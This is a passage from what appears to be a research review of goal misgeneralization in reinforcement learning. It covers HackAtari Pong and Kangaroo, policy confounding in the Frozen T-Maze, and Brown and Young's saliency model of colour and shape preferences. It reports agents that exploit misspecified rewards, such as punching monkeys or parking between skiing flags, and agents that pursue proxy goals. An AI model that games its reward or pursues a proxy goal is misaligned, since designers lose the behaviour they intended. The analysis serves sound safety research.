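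The object-based agents give some reason to describe the fault as a wrong goal rather than a mistaken estimate of the ball's height. Their input contained the ball's exact height, so they didn't need to estimate it from anything else, yet the fault remained. This evidence isn't decisive, because a decision tree that compares the heights of two paddles has no separate components for what the agent wants and what it believes about the ball. In a neural network, researchers could look for an internal variable that tracks the ball correctly when the opponent stands still. If they found one and the paddle followed the opponent anyway, a mistaken estimate would be a poor explanation.

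A more serious objection is that the agents may have stopped playing competently. Goal misgeneralization requires capable pursuit of a different goal, and a score of −21 isn't evidence of capability, since an agent whose paddle never moved would do about as badly. The result with the invisible opponent is especially weak evidence. An agent whose goal is to stay level with the opponent then has nothing to follow, so its failure can't show that it is pursuing that goal well.

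The motionless opponent makes a better test. If the agent has learned the rival goal, it should move to the opponent's height and wait there while the ball goes past. Recording the gap between the paddles would show whether it does, whereas scores can't distinguish an agent that waits in the wrong place from one that moves erratically. The SCoBots' decision tree makes this behavior plausible for them. The rival goal alone probably doesn't describe the pixel agents that averaged −4.38, because that score corresponds to losing by about 21 points to 17, and an agent that consistently ignored the ball would be unlikely to win so many points.

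Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could do the intended task after a little further tuning. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier results in which pixel agents trained directly on the Pong variations did as well as agents trained on the normal game. These results show that such networks can learn to play against a motionless opponent, but not that an agent trained on normal Pong would need only a little tuning to do so.

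Pong is therefore strong evidence that agents with good object representations can still rely on a spurious factor. Whether it is also an example of goal misgeneralization depends on what the agent's paddle does when the opponent's position no longer matches the ball's, which we can't determine from the published scores.

### When the reward itself is wrong

A similar-looking failure in Kangaroo, another Atari game, has a different cause. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. She also earns points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues report that this earns more reward overall than rescuing the joey. Their agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys.

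Here the agent does what the written reward favours, so the fault is reward misspecification. Better factors wouldn't fix this, because an agent that represented the monkeys, floors and joey perfectly would have even more reason to keep punching. In Pong, by contrast, the written reward does favour hitting the ball past the opponent, and an agent that follows the wrong paddle scores poorly on that same reward.

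Delfosse and colleagues therefore fixed the problem by changing the reward. They added a bonus for climbing and for moving along each floor in the right direction, and the new agents completed the level. These agents also averaged a game score of 4,050, compared with 2,777 for agents without the bonus, so the shorter training runs don't on their own show that punching scores more points. With ten times as much training, however, the PPO agents in the HackAtari study reached about 13,500 points.

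One HackAtari variation complicates this division. It removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so nothing prevents the kangaroo from climbing to the joey. People's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, but none of the six kinds of pixel agent reached 100, though they had scored thousands in the normal game. The joey was still worth points, so this time the agents did badly even by the written reward. They may have kept looking for monkeys, which would be goal misgeneralization on top of a misspecified reward. Or they may have lacked the capability, having never learned to climb because punching earned so many points in training.

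Objects make it easy to write an extra reward, but that reward can still be misspecified. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distances to the two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so they had to add another reward for speed.

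## Can an agent's own habits make a factor spurious?

In Pong, the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball came from the game's program. An agent can also create such a link through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) illustrates this with an office robot that learns to fetch coffee and make copies. The robot can reach the coffee machine along a corridor or through the printer room, but takes the corridor because it is shorter. It therefore enters the printer room only when someone has ordered copies, and it can learn to make copies whenever it is there. If the corridor is later blocked, a robot that has learned this will enter the printer room on its way to fetch coffee and make copies instead.

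Being in the printer room is correlated with an order for copies only because the robot stays out of the room at other times. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The agent's policy affects which variables occur together, and the agent then learns from the resulting correlations.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then must cross to the right-hand side and enter the goal of the same colour, which earns 1 point. Entering the other goal loses 1 point, and every step loses 0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it has to rely on a memory of past observations.

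The agent comes to ignore the signal in three stages:

1. While it still moves at random, its location reveals nothing about the signal. To predict the reward, it needs both.
2. As it improves, it settles on one route for each signal, such as the upper row after green and the lower row after purple.
3. Once the routes no longer overlap, the agent is in the upper row only if the signal was green. Its location now determines the correct goal, so it can ignore the signal after the first move without losing any reward.

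The agent now relies on its location instead of the signal. To see what happens off the usual path, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower rows. The agent could have made the same detour in the original maze. After slipping, an agent that saw green is where it normally goes after purple, and it can no longer choose the correct goal. Average returns over ten training runs fell.

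The researchers also checked directly whether the agents ignored the signal. They switched only the signal's colour in an agent's memory and measured how much the probabilities of the agent's actions changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect at the top right of the maze, so the network had learned to use the right factor late in the maze. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the signal's influence on the first move had grown.

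### Enough for every path, or only for the usual one

Suau and colleagues define the problem for factored MDPs. A representation Φ keeps some of the variables in a state and drops the rest. It is Markov if, whenever two states s and s′ look the same, so that Φ(s) = Φ(s′), every action a satisfies

R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and P(g | s, a) = P(g | s′, a)

for each group g of states that look the same. This is the condition for an abstraction that keeps the model. A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any more variables would break the condition. In the maze, the signal and the current location form a minimal representation.

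A π-Markov representation only has to meet the same condition for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. Under the best policy, location alone is enough after the first move. An agent that always stays put needs no variables, because its reward and location never change.

The do-operator from causal inference shows what the weaker condition misses. It marks a variable that someone sets by intervention, as opposed to one that they merely observe:

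R(location = green goal) = +1, but R(do(location = green goal)) = +1 or −1

If you observe a well-trained agent at the green goal, the signal must have been green, but if you put the agent there yourself, the signal could have been either colour. A policy confounds a representation when observing and intervening give different rewards or next states. Suau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one, so an agent that leaves out variables in this way is relying on its own habits.

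A routine can also bring in factors that the task doesn't need. In another of their examples, an agent always starts in the same cell, follows a fixed route to a goal, and can see both its location and a clock. As long as the route never varies, the clock alone determines the best move. If an agent that steers by the clock is then delayed for one step, it will make its next turn one cell too early.

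### Disturbing the routine

Suau and colleagues tested two other small environments. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near the start of a corridor and opens a door at the far end. In Diversion, it crosses a maze with seven columns and two rows, and it normally stays in the top row. It always sees eight binary digits, seven for the column and one for the row, so forgetting can't explain a failure there.

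| Environment | What the agent ignores | What it uses instead | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | the signal | its location | ice pushes it into the other row |
| Key2Door | whether it has the key | its position in the corridor | it starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | its row | its column | a diversion forces it into the bottom row |

The results depended on how varied the training data were. PPO learns only from the current policy's experience, and in all three environments its returns in the changed version rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on a route. DQN also learns from a store of older experience. It performed optimally in both the original and changed versions when the store held 100,000 steps, but its performance in the changed versions also fell when the store held only the latest 10,000. DQN had stopped taking random actions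 after 20,000 steps, so the smaller store eventually contained little except its routine behavior.

Randomness helped in some cases. In the T-Maze, the small store was enough for DQN if it kept taking random actions 10 per cent of the time. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones protected it in the T-Maze and Diversion, but not in Key2Door. In a follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated that in a similar corridor even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key on 83.2 per cent of its visits to the cell beside the door. This suggests that random actions didn't help in Key2Door because they rarely bring the agent to the door without the key, which is the situation that would separate the two factors.

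### A correlation that the levels don't contain

Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of their training levels, so the coin and that position were correlated whatever the agent did. In the T-Maze, by contrast, the signal and the row become correlated only through the agent's routine, so designers could inspect the maze before training and find nothing wrong. A test partway through training could also mislead them, since the agent used the signal after 10,000 steps and later ignored it. The signal became a missing factor because the agent got better at its task, although neither the maze nor the reward changed.

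Sometimes the designers and the agent create the correlation together. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes four cross-shaped mazes, each with its own background colour and starting position. The colour perfectly predicts the best move along the shortest routes, but has no predictive value across all the positions the agent could reach. PPO agents mastered the four mazes but failed when the background was white, a colour they hadn't seen in training. Agents that began each training episode by exploring, and learned only from the rest of the episode, did much better with the white background.

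A poor policy can also hide a factor. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. Early on, the agent rarely chopped any, so there were usually ten trees and their number hardly varied. As it improved, it cut down nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to hold back when few were left. It recovered because it kept learning and the trees always grew back eventually, but when the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, it drove them extinct.

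Some evidence comes from more complex tasks. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control simulated robots, then had each agent take over from another in the middle of a successful run. Agents trained with the PPO algorithm to control a humanoid robot failed in 3.9 per cent of ordinary tests, but in 81.6 per cent of takeovers from other PPO agents. With the SAC algorithm, the figures were 0.92 and 38.0 per cent. Each agent tended to balance the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture. Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which agents rely on features of their usual postures. But Lan and colleagues didn't identify any variable that the agents had stopped using, and the agents may just have been unprepared for unfamiliar postures.

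Whether a language-model agent learns a correlation that designers plant may depend on what it has already learned to do. Yang and colleagues found that tags on factual questions could trigger needless web searches, but code-like tags on mathematical questions did not lead to a similar habit of calling Python. During training, accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on the factual questions but stayed at 45 to 50 per cent on the mathematical ones. Perhaps the agent links a tag to a tool only once it uses that tool successfully. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-like tags on factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

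Agents that store memories could reinforce their own errors more directly. According to *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), an agent that acts on a spurious correlation stores a record of doing so, which it may later retrieve as evidence. In one test on household tasks, adding a memory system raised a model's accuracy from 51.9 to 76.3 per cent, but it also raised the rate of spurious reasoning from 7.3 to 61.8 per cent on cases with a hidden common cause. The researchers selected these correlations for their benchmark, so the result doesn't show that an agent's routine created them.

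### Giving rare experiences more weight

The follow-up by Suau examines a quantity that many learning algorithms already use. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and the simpler REINFORCE, make an action more or less likely according to a score. One possible score is Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Another is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

where V(Φ(s)) is the average value of all the states that look like s to the agent. Programmers normally subtract V to make learning less noisy. Suau shows that the result can also be written as

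A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state-action pair occurs among all the pairs that look the same, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. The first bracket shrinks as the pair becomes more common.

Key2Door shows the effect. Reaching the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. Suppose the agent is in the cell beside the door and registers only its location:

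| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key in this cell | Advantage of moving to the door with the key | Advantage of moving to the door without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values for the two moves are 1 and 0 in every row. Training on them pushes the agent towards the door at full strength after every success and doesn't push it away after a failure. Training on advantages instead barely pushes it towards the door after a routine success, but pushes it strongly away after a rare failure.

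The two scores produce the same update when averaged over unlimited experience. The difference between them matters because each update uses only a small sample, which in these experiments is a batch of 32 steps. When the agent chooses the best action 80 per cent of the time, it lacks the key on only about 0.3 per cent of its visits to the cell. Even if a batch consisted of 32 independent visits to the cell, the agent would have the key on every visit in about nine batches out of ten.

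Suau trained PPO and REINFORCE agents with each score in all three environments, running each setting ten times. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and changed versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the changed ones. After 100,000 steps in the T-Maze, the Q-value agents largely ignored the signal after the start, but the advantage agents used it throughout.

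PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau hypothesizes that this happened because most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the extra weight on rare experiences. In the new experiments, PPO with this rescaling again failed in the changed Key2Door. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

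The formula assumes that the agent estimates Q from the full state, for example from the rewards it receives, so it no longer holds as stated if a network that has dropped a variable estimates both Q and V. Giving a situation extra weight also can't help if it never occurs in the data. Suau doesn't guarantee that advantages will lead an agent to the right factors, and draws no conclusion about complex environments.

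The cause of the improvement isn't entirely clear either. In the T-Maze, the advantage agents kept using many different routes, while the Q-value agents settled on one for each signal. That variety could have kept the signal useful regardless of how much weight the rare experiences received. A proposition accompanying Suau's dissertation, *Leveraging Factored State Representations for Enhanced Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recommends that agents deliberately intervene in their environments to stress-test what they have learned.

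### Wrong goals or wrong beliefs?

Suppose the maze agent sees green, slips into the lower row and heads for the purple goal. It might have the wrong goal of reaching the end of whichever row it is in. Or it might have the right goal but falsely believe that the signal was purple. As in Pong, the agent's movements alone can't show which is true. Here the two descriptions are also nearly the same, because the signal's only function is to specify which goal to pursue. Likewise, if the office robot is wrong about the order, it carries out the wrong errand.

 

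Both cases would naturally count as goal misgeneralization under a behavioural definition, as long as the agent still travels competently. The reported results of the ice experiment include returns but not routes, so they don't establish that it does. The experiment also didn't test whether a little tuning would restore the intended behaviour. That seems plausible, since earlier in training the network used the signal late in the maze.

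Key2Door is a borderline case. An agent that walks to the door without the key behaves as if it believed it had the key. But in the 2025 version, the agent can always see whether it has the key and has learned not to use that information, and "go to the door" describes its behaviour just as well. In Diversion, a false belief is the better description, because the agent acts in the bottom row as if it were in the top one and no other obvious goal explains its moves. The humanoid robots that fell over showed a failure of capability.

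False beliefs of this kind can last because the agent's own actions never test them. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a steady state in which an agent takes the best action according to its causal beliefs, and those beliefs can explain the feedback it gets. Similarly, the maze agent never enters the lower row after a green signal, so every trip fits the rule that the lower row leads to the right goal.

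Showing the maze agent the signal again after it slips could help distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal. If the agent then changed course, a false belief would be the more likely explanation. If it didn't, it would be following the row regardless of the signal.

Shah and colleagues give a clearer example, in which an agent's own success reveals that it learned the wrong goal. Their agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster hits it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained it in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The agent could see the whole grid, so it did not have to guess whether any monsters were left. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced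 grids without monsters, and they stopped seeking out shields once the monsters were gone.

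## Can the structure of a decomposition predict how a goal will fail?

Researchers usually explain a misgeneralized goal by watching an agent do something odd and then looking for the factor behind it. Brown and Young instead tried to predict the behaviour from the agent's training history. They trained 298 agents on different goals in a task with two obvious factors, colour and shape. They then fitted a small model of how training changes the value an agent places on each colour and shape. The model depends mainly on saliency, which is how quickly a feature gains influence over what the agent pursues.

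### The agents and their tests

Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid in which every cell has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as a 128 × 128 pixel image. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 points for each step that does not reach it. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps. The goal object can be black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring.

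Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps, with each red and black object in turn as the second goal, which produced 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each use one colour channel, so the results should be similar. The other 190 agents came from training sequences with distractors, which are extra objects that give no reward.

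In the tests, each maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one, if either, the agent reached first. They added a colour (green) and two shapes (a filled circle and a hollow diamond) that had never belonged to a goal. That made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of more than 8 million episodes across all agents.

Training doesn't require an agent to have consistent preferences among these objects. It could prefer a ring to a plus, a plus to a cross, and a cross to a ring. To check, Brown and Young scored each object using the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' scores determines how often each is expected to win. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it preferred in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, so the agents' preferences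 were fairly consistent.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Among the features that appeared in goals, crosses had the strongest influence and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Training on a second goal didn't erase the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds after 3 million steps in which neither feature was rewarded. Existing values could also block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

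### Latent policy gradients

The model, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. A table called the saliency matrix, S, turns these numbers into a value for each feature:

vᵢ = ∑ⱼ Sᵢⱼ wⱼ

An object's value V is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If a maze contains objects A and B, the agent reaches A first with probability

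P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + 1]

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, an outcome that always has a value of 0.

The model then simulates training. With only the goal object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = exp(V) / [1 + exp(V)]. Each simulated step changes w in the direction that most increases

J = p + τ [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

The part in square brackets is the entropy, which is highest when p is 1/2. It favours some randomness and so keeps the goal's value from growing forever. The direction and size of each step are given by

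∇J = (1 − τV) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

where φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the goal's colour and shape. The weights can move only along the line Sᵀφ, and they stop when V reaches 1/τ. If there is a second goal, the simulation continues from wherever the first one left the weights.

The weight settings that give the first goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat plane. Training moves the weights to the nearest point on it, a step called projection. A second stage then moves them to the nearest point on the second goal's hyperplane. Each stage therefore makes the smallest change to the weights that gives the current goal its full value, and it alters values learned earlier only as a side effect.

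Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the test results: the 55 free entries of S, the constant τ and one starting value for all the weights. These numbers are the same for every agent, so the model's predictions for two agents differ only because their training differed.

### What should an agent trained on a red cross choose?

Multiplying S by its transpose gives a second matrix, SSᵀ, that shows how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. These are some of its published entries for the two features of a red cross:

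| Feature in training | Effect on red | Effect on blue | Effect on cross | Effect on plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.587 |
| cross | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −1.025 |

If the weights start at zero and training runs until they stop moving, the value of an object o after training on a goal g is

V(o) = (1/τ) × K(o, g) / K(g, g)

where K(o, g) adds up the four entries that pair a feature of o with a feature of g. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the red cross itself ends up with a value of 1/0.698, or about 1.43. The three sums are:

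- red cross: 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 12.570
- blue cross: −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866
- red plus: 4.516 − 0.414 + 0.587 − 1.025 = 3.664

The blue cross is therefore worth 1.43 × 7.866 / 12.570, or about 0.90, and the red plus about 0.42. In a maze with both objects, the agent should reach the blue cross first 49 per cent of the time, the red plus first 31 per cent, and neither 20 per cent. When it reaches either object, it should reach the blue cross first about 62 per cent of the time.

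Starting from zero is a simplification. The fitted starting weight is −0.372, so untrained agents slightly tend to avoid every object. With that starting weight, the blue cross ends at 0.57 and the red plus at −1.02, and the blue cross's share rises to about 83 per cent.

A red diamond gives the opposite result because the diagonal entry for diamonds is only 3.500, less than red's 4.516. With weights that start at zero, an agent trained on a red diamond should choose a red plus over a blue diamond about 61 per cent of the time. Designers who wanted diamonds would therefore get an agent that mostly pursues red objects, even though those who wanted crosses would get one that mostly pursues crosses. The training is equally ambiguous in both cases, so a list of the factors that fit the reward wouldn't reveal this difference.

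The model also shows how a distractor can remove the ambiguity. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue cross, the weights move in the direction

(1 − P_goal) Sᵀφ_goal − P_distractor Sᵀφ_distractor

"Cross" appears in both terms, and its total share is 1 − P_goal − P_distractor, the probability of reaching neither object. Once the agent always reaches one of the two objects, training stops reinforcing the cross shape but keeps strengthening red relative to blue.

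### Persistence and blocking

Applying the same calculation to two-stage training shows how much the history matters. The last column uses the fitted starting weight instead of zero.

| Training | Value of blue cross | Value of red plus | Chooses blue cross | With fitted start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cross only | 0.90 | 0.42 | 62% | 83% |
| red diamond, then red cross | 0.28 | 1.29 | 27% | 15% |
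| red cross, then red diamond | 0.73 | 1.16 | 39% | 37% |

The first two agents both end up valuing a red cross at 1.43, so testing them on red crosses wouldn't tell them apart. But they should make opposite choices between a blue cross and a red plus.

Blocking explains most of the difference. The red diamond raises the value of a red cross to 0.60 before the second stage starts, mostly through the colour they share. The second stage only has to add 0.83 instead of 1.43, so it changes the weights less. This alone lowers the value of a blue cross from 0.90 to 0.52. The rest of the drop comes from the first stage, which makes blue crosses slightly unattractive.

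The persistence of an earlier goal follows from the same geometry. If an agent trains on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, the blue diamond's value falls only from 1.43 to 1.30. The blue cross ends up at 1.68, higher than the red cross at 1.43, because it combines the color from the first stage with the shape from the second. The agent should therefore slightly prefer the blue cross, which it was never rewarded for finding, to the red cross, which it has just spent 3 million steps learning to find.

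Brown and Young took their inspiration from a model of animal learning, the Rescorla-Wagner model. *How common is a common error term?* gives its formula as

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ∑V)

Here ΔV is the change in how strongly an animal associates a signal, such as a light, with an outcome, such as food. The constants α and β are learning rates, λ is the total amount of association the outcome can support, and ∑V is the combined strength of all the signals present. If a light already predicts food, a tone added later gains little association with the food, because ∑V is already close to λ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes how the equation accounts for this effect, called blocking, in animals. The factor 1 − τV has the same effect in the maze model, since it shrinks as the goal's combined value approaches 1/τ.

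### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young measured each prediction's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from what the agent did, which is 0 for a perfect match. They compared their model with simpler models and with two limits they found by fitting values directly to each agent's choices. The last column excludes near-ties and episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

| Model | Average error | Favourite predicted correctly |
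|---|---|---|
| equal chance for every outcome | 0.3679 | not applicable |
| only the latest goal counts | 0.2041 | 71.69% |
| no effects between different features | 0.1765 | 75.26% |
| pairs of features have their own values, but no effects between features | 0.1605 | 77.29% |
| all goals count, in no particular order | 0.1534 | 78.58% |
| latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 79.03% |
| limit with one value per feature for each agent | 0.1247 | not given |
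| limit with one value per object for each agent | 0.0921 | not given |

The model achieves 79 per cent of the largest reduction in error, relative to an equal-chance guess, that is possible with one value per object. It also picks the favourite correctly 79 per cent of the time. That is respectable compared with the 90 per cent achieved by Elo scores, since those scores were based on the same agent's other choices.

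The most convincing results show that the fitted saliencies can help predict the behaviour of agents trained differently from those used to fit them. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, its average error on two-stage agents was 0.1851, compared with 0.3776 for the equal-chance guess and 0.2644 for the rival model that considers only the latest goal. A model fitted without distractors had an error of 0.1535 on training sequences that included them.

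The rival model that ignores order does nearly as well as the full model. In cross-validation, with a quarter of the training sequences held out at a time, their errors were 0.1554 and 0.1532 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.003. The small gap is understandable because the rival still includes the first goal, so it captures persistence. Brown and Young also saw strong order effects only when the two goals shared a feature, and just 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared exactly one. Order mattered more in the transfer test from one stage to two, where the rival's error was 0.2018. Brown and Young suspect that their model doesn't fully capture how order works.

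Comparing the two limits shows that an object's value is not just the sum of a colour's value and a shape's value. Allowing each object its own value reduces the error from 0.1247 to 0.0921. This gap is too large to be due to chance, since each agent's values are based on 27,600 test episodes. Slightly more than half of the model's avoidable error comes from assuming that values add up, and the rest comes from failing to predict the feature values from training.

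Kernel theory suggests one reason the sum falls short. In the models that Lippl and Stachenfeld studied, the value of a combination seen in training is the sum of the values of its parts plus a correction specific to that combination. An agent trained on a red cross might likewise value red crosses more than the sum of the values it gives to "red" and "cross". Lippl and Stachenfeld also found that moving two digits closer together in an image made a convolutional network represent them more as a combination. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the maze agents might also represent them partly as a combination.

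### Easy features and informative features

In mazes without distractors, colour and shape predict the reward equally well, so their difference in influence must have another cause. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right answer in training, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

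Researchers built artificial classification tasks from two hidden features and made one more available by amplifying its signal. When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, networks could prefer the amplified feature even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed this bias more strongly. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, the network likewise favoured the object that covered more pixels, even if its colour predicted the class less reliably.

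Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a simple network with one hidden layer, using several approximations. The network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the amplification and μ rises with predictivity. If one feature is 90 per cent predictive (μ = 1.28) and another is 85 per cent predictive (μ = 1.04), the network relies more on the second once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong, a bias that a linear network does not have.

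*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes why a network may never fully learn the losing feature. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, each example corrects the network in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. An example with p = 0.5 produces a correction 50 times as large as one with p = 0.99. If the network quickly learns a feature that gets most examples right, those examples then produce too little correction for it to develop other useful features.

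In one demonstration, a small network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When a straight line couldn't separate them, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies changed this. The paper also proves, for two coupled features in a simplified network, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The result concerns classifiers, but it closely parallels the blocking in the maze agents.

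Training can even make a feature harder to find in a network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images where colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, colour could be read nearly perfectly from the networks' internal activity, but shape was harder to read from some layers than it had been before training. A surplus factor can therefore push the intended one towards becoming a missing factor. Colour was also the easiest feature to read from the untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. The trained networks preferred features in the same order, so testing an untrained network can give useful warning of which features it will prefer after training.

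If this held generally, one could estimate saliencies before training an agent. But availability has no obvious unique mathematical definition, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label, so the measurement didn't cleanly separate availability from predictivity.

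### Why shape here and colour elsewhere?

Most of the comparable evidence suggests that learners favour colour. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, and all three relied overwhelmingly on colour.

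Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to the biases of convolutional networks, citing *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018). But the networks in that paper acquired a shape bias from their training examples. Hill, Clark and colleagues explicitly dispute that the architecture is responsible in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017). They trained agents with convolutional vision to find objects named by a single word, then tested them with words that could refer to either a colour or a shape. Agents that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words preferred colour. A clear preference for shape appeared only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words.

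Training can't fully explain the maze agents' behaviour, since each of their goals had one colour and one shape. The way the game draws its objects may matter more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the earlier colour preference to the colour channel an agent used to detect its goal. On a black background, no channel shows both a pure red object and a pure blue one.

The goals in Brown and Young's mazes are black and must be visible, so the floor can't be black. Suppose the floor is white, which is bright in every channel. A red object then disappears in the red channel but is dark in the green and blue channels. A blue object is dark in the red and green channels. An agent that relied on the green channel would see a red cross and a blue cross as identical dark figures, and would seem to generalise by shape.

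The saliency matrix offers some support for this idea. Against a white floor, a black object is dark in all three channels, so it shares two dark channels with any red, blue or green object. Any two of those three colours share only one. In SSᵀ, the entries linking black with red, blue and green are all positive, from 0.485 to 0.685, while those linking red, blue and green with each other are all negative, from −0.300 to −0.695. Brown and Young didn't test this explanation, but training the same agents on a dark floor could test it.

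A general ranking of colour and shape may not exist. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from images and measured how much accuracy dropped. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended mostly on shape, those trained on medical images on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture. Burgert and colleagues also point out that a network may prefer one cue when two conflict but depend more on another in ordinary images. The maze tests mostly measure preferences under conflict, so they don't fully show which features an agent needs to recognise its goal.

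### Whose factors are they?

The results make a good case that the structure of a decomposition can predict how a goal will fail, at least in this setting. With a list of features and a fitted saliency matrix S, one can work out which object an agent is likely to pursue instead of the intended one. The matrix also makes some possible mismatches measurable. A row of zeros in S would indicate a missing factor, since training could never change its value, and two identical rows would indicate merged factors, since training would always change their values by the same amount.

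But Brown and Young supplied the list of factors, and the agents learned from pixels. If the agents themselves divided the world into colour and shape, training on one colour or shape shouldn't affect the value they give to another. Yet allowing for such effects reduced the model's average error from 0.1765 to 0.1513.

The pattern among the shapes is telling. A person would probably group the diamond with the hollow diamond and the filled circle with the ring, because their outlines match. The relevant entries of SSᵀ suggest a different grouping:

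| Shape in training | Test shape with the same outline | Test shape with the same filling |
|---|---|---|
| diamond | hollow diamond: −0.003 | filled circle: 1.277 |
| ring | filled circle: 0.249 | hollow diamond: 0.729 |

Training on a diamond raised the value of filled circles but not of hollow diamonds, and training on a ring raised the value of hollow diamonds more than filled circles. The agents may have been sensitive to whether a shape was filled or hollow, which wasn't on the researchers' list of factors. Each shape was only 16 pixels wide, so outlines may have been hard to distinguish.

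We should interpret individual entries in S with some caution, because every object has exactly one colour and one shape. If the weights start at zero, adding the same numbers to every colour's row and subtracting them from every shape's row leaves all predictions unchanged. We can therefore learn more from the agents' choices about whole objects, and about differences between two shapes or two colours, than about the separate value of "red" or "cross".

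The additive formula also cannot represent some goals, such as pursuing red crosses and blue rings while avoiding blue crosses and red rings. Brown and Young expect that other versions of the model could handle such goals, but the only one they have tried is the rival version that gave pairs of features their own values. They trained all their agents in mazes, using the same convolutional network design and the PPO algorithm, with at most two training stages.

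They also trained only one agent for each training sequence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents developed different preferences when only the random seed changed, and a model that uses only the sequence of goals can't predict such differences. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from differences between seeds, but measuring how much would require training several agents per sequence.

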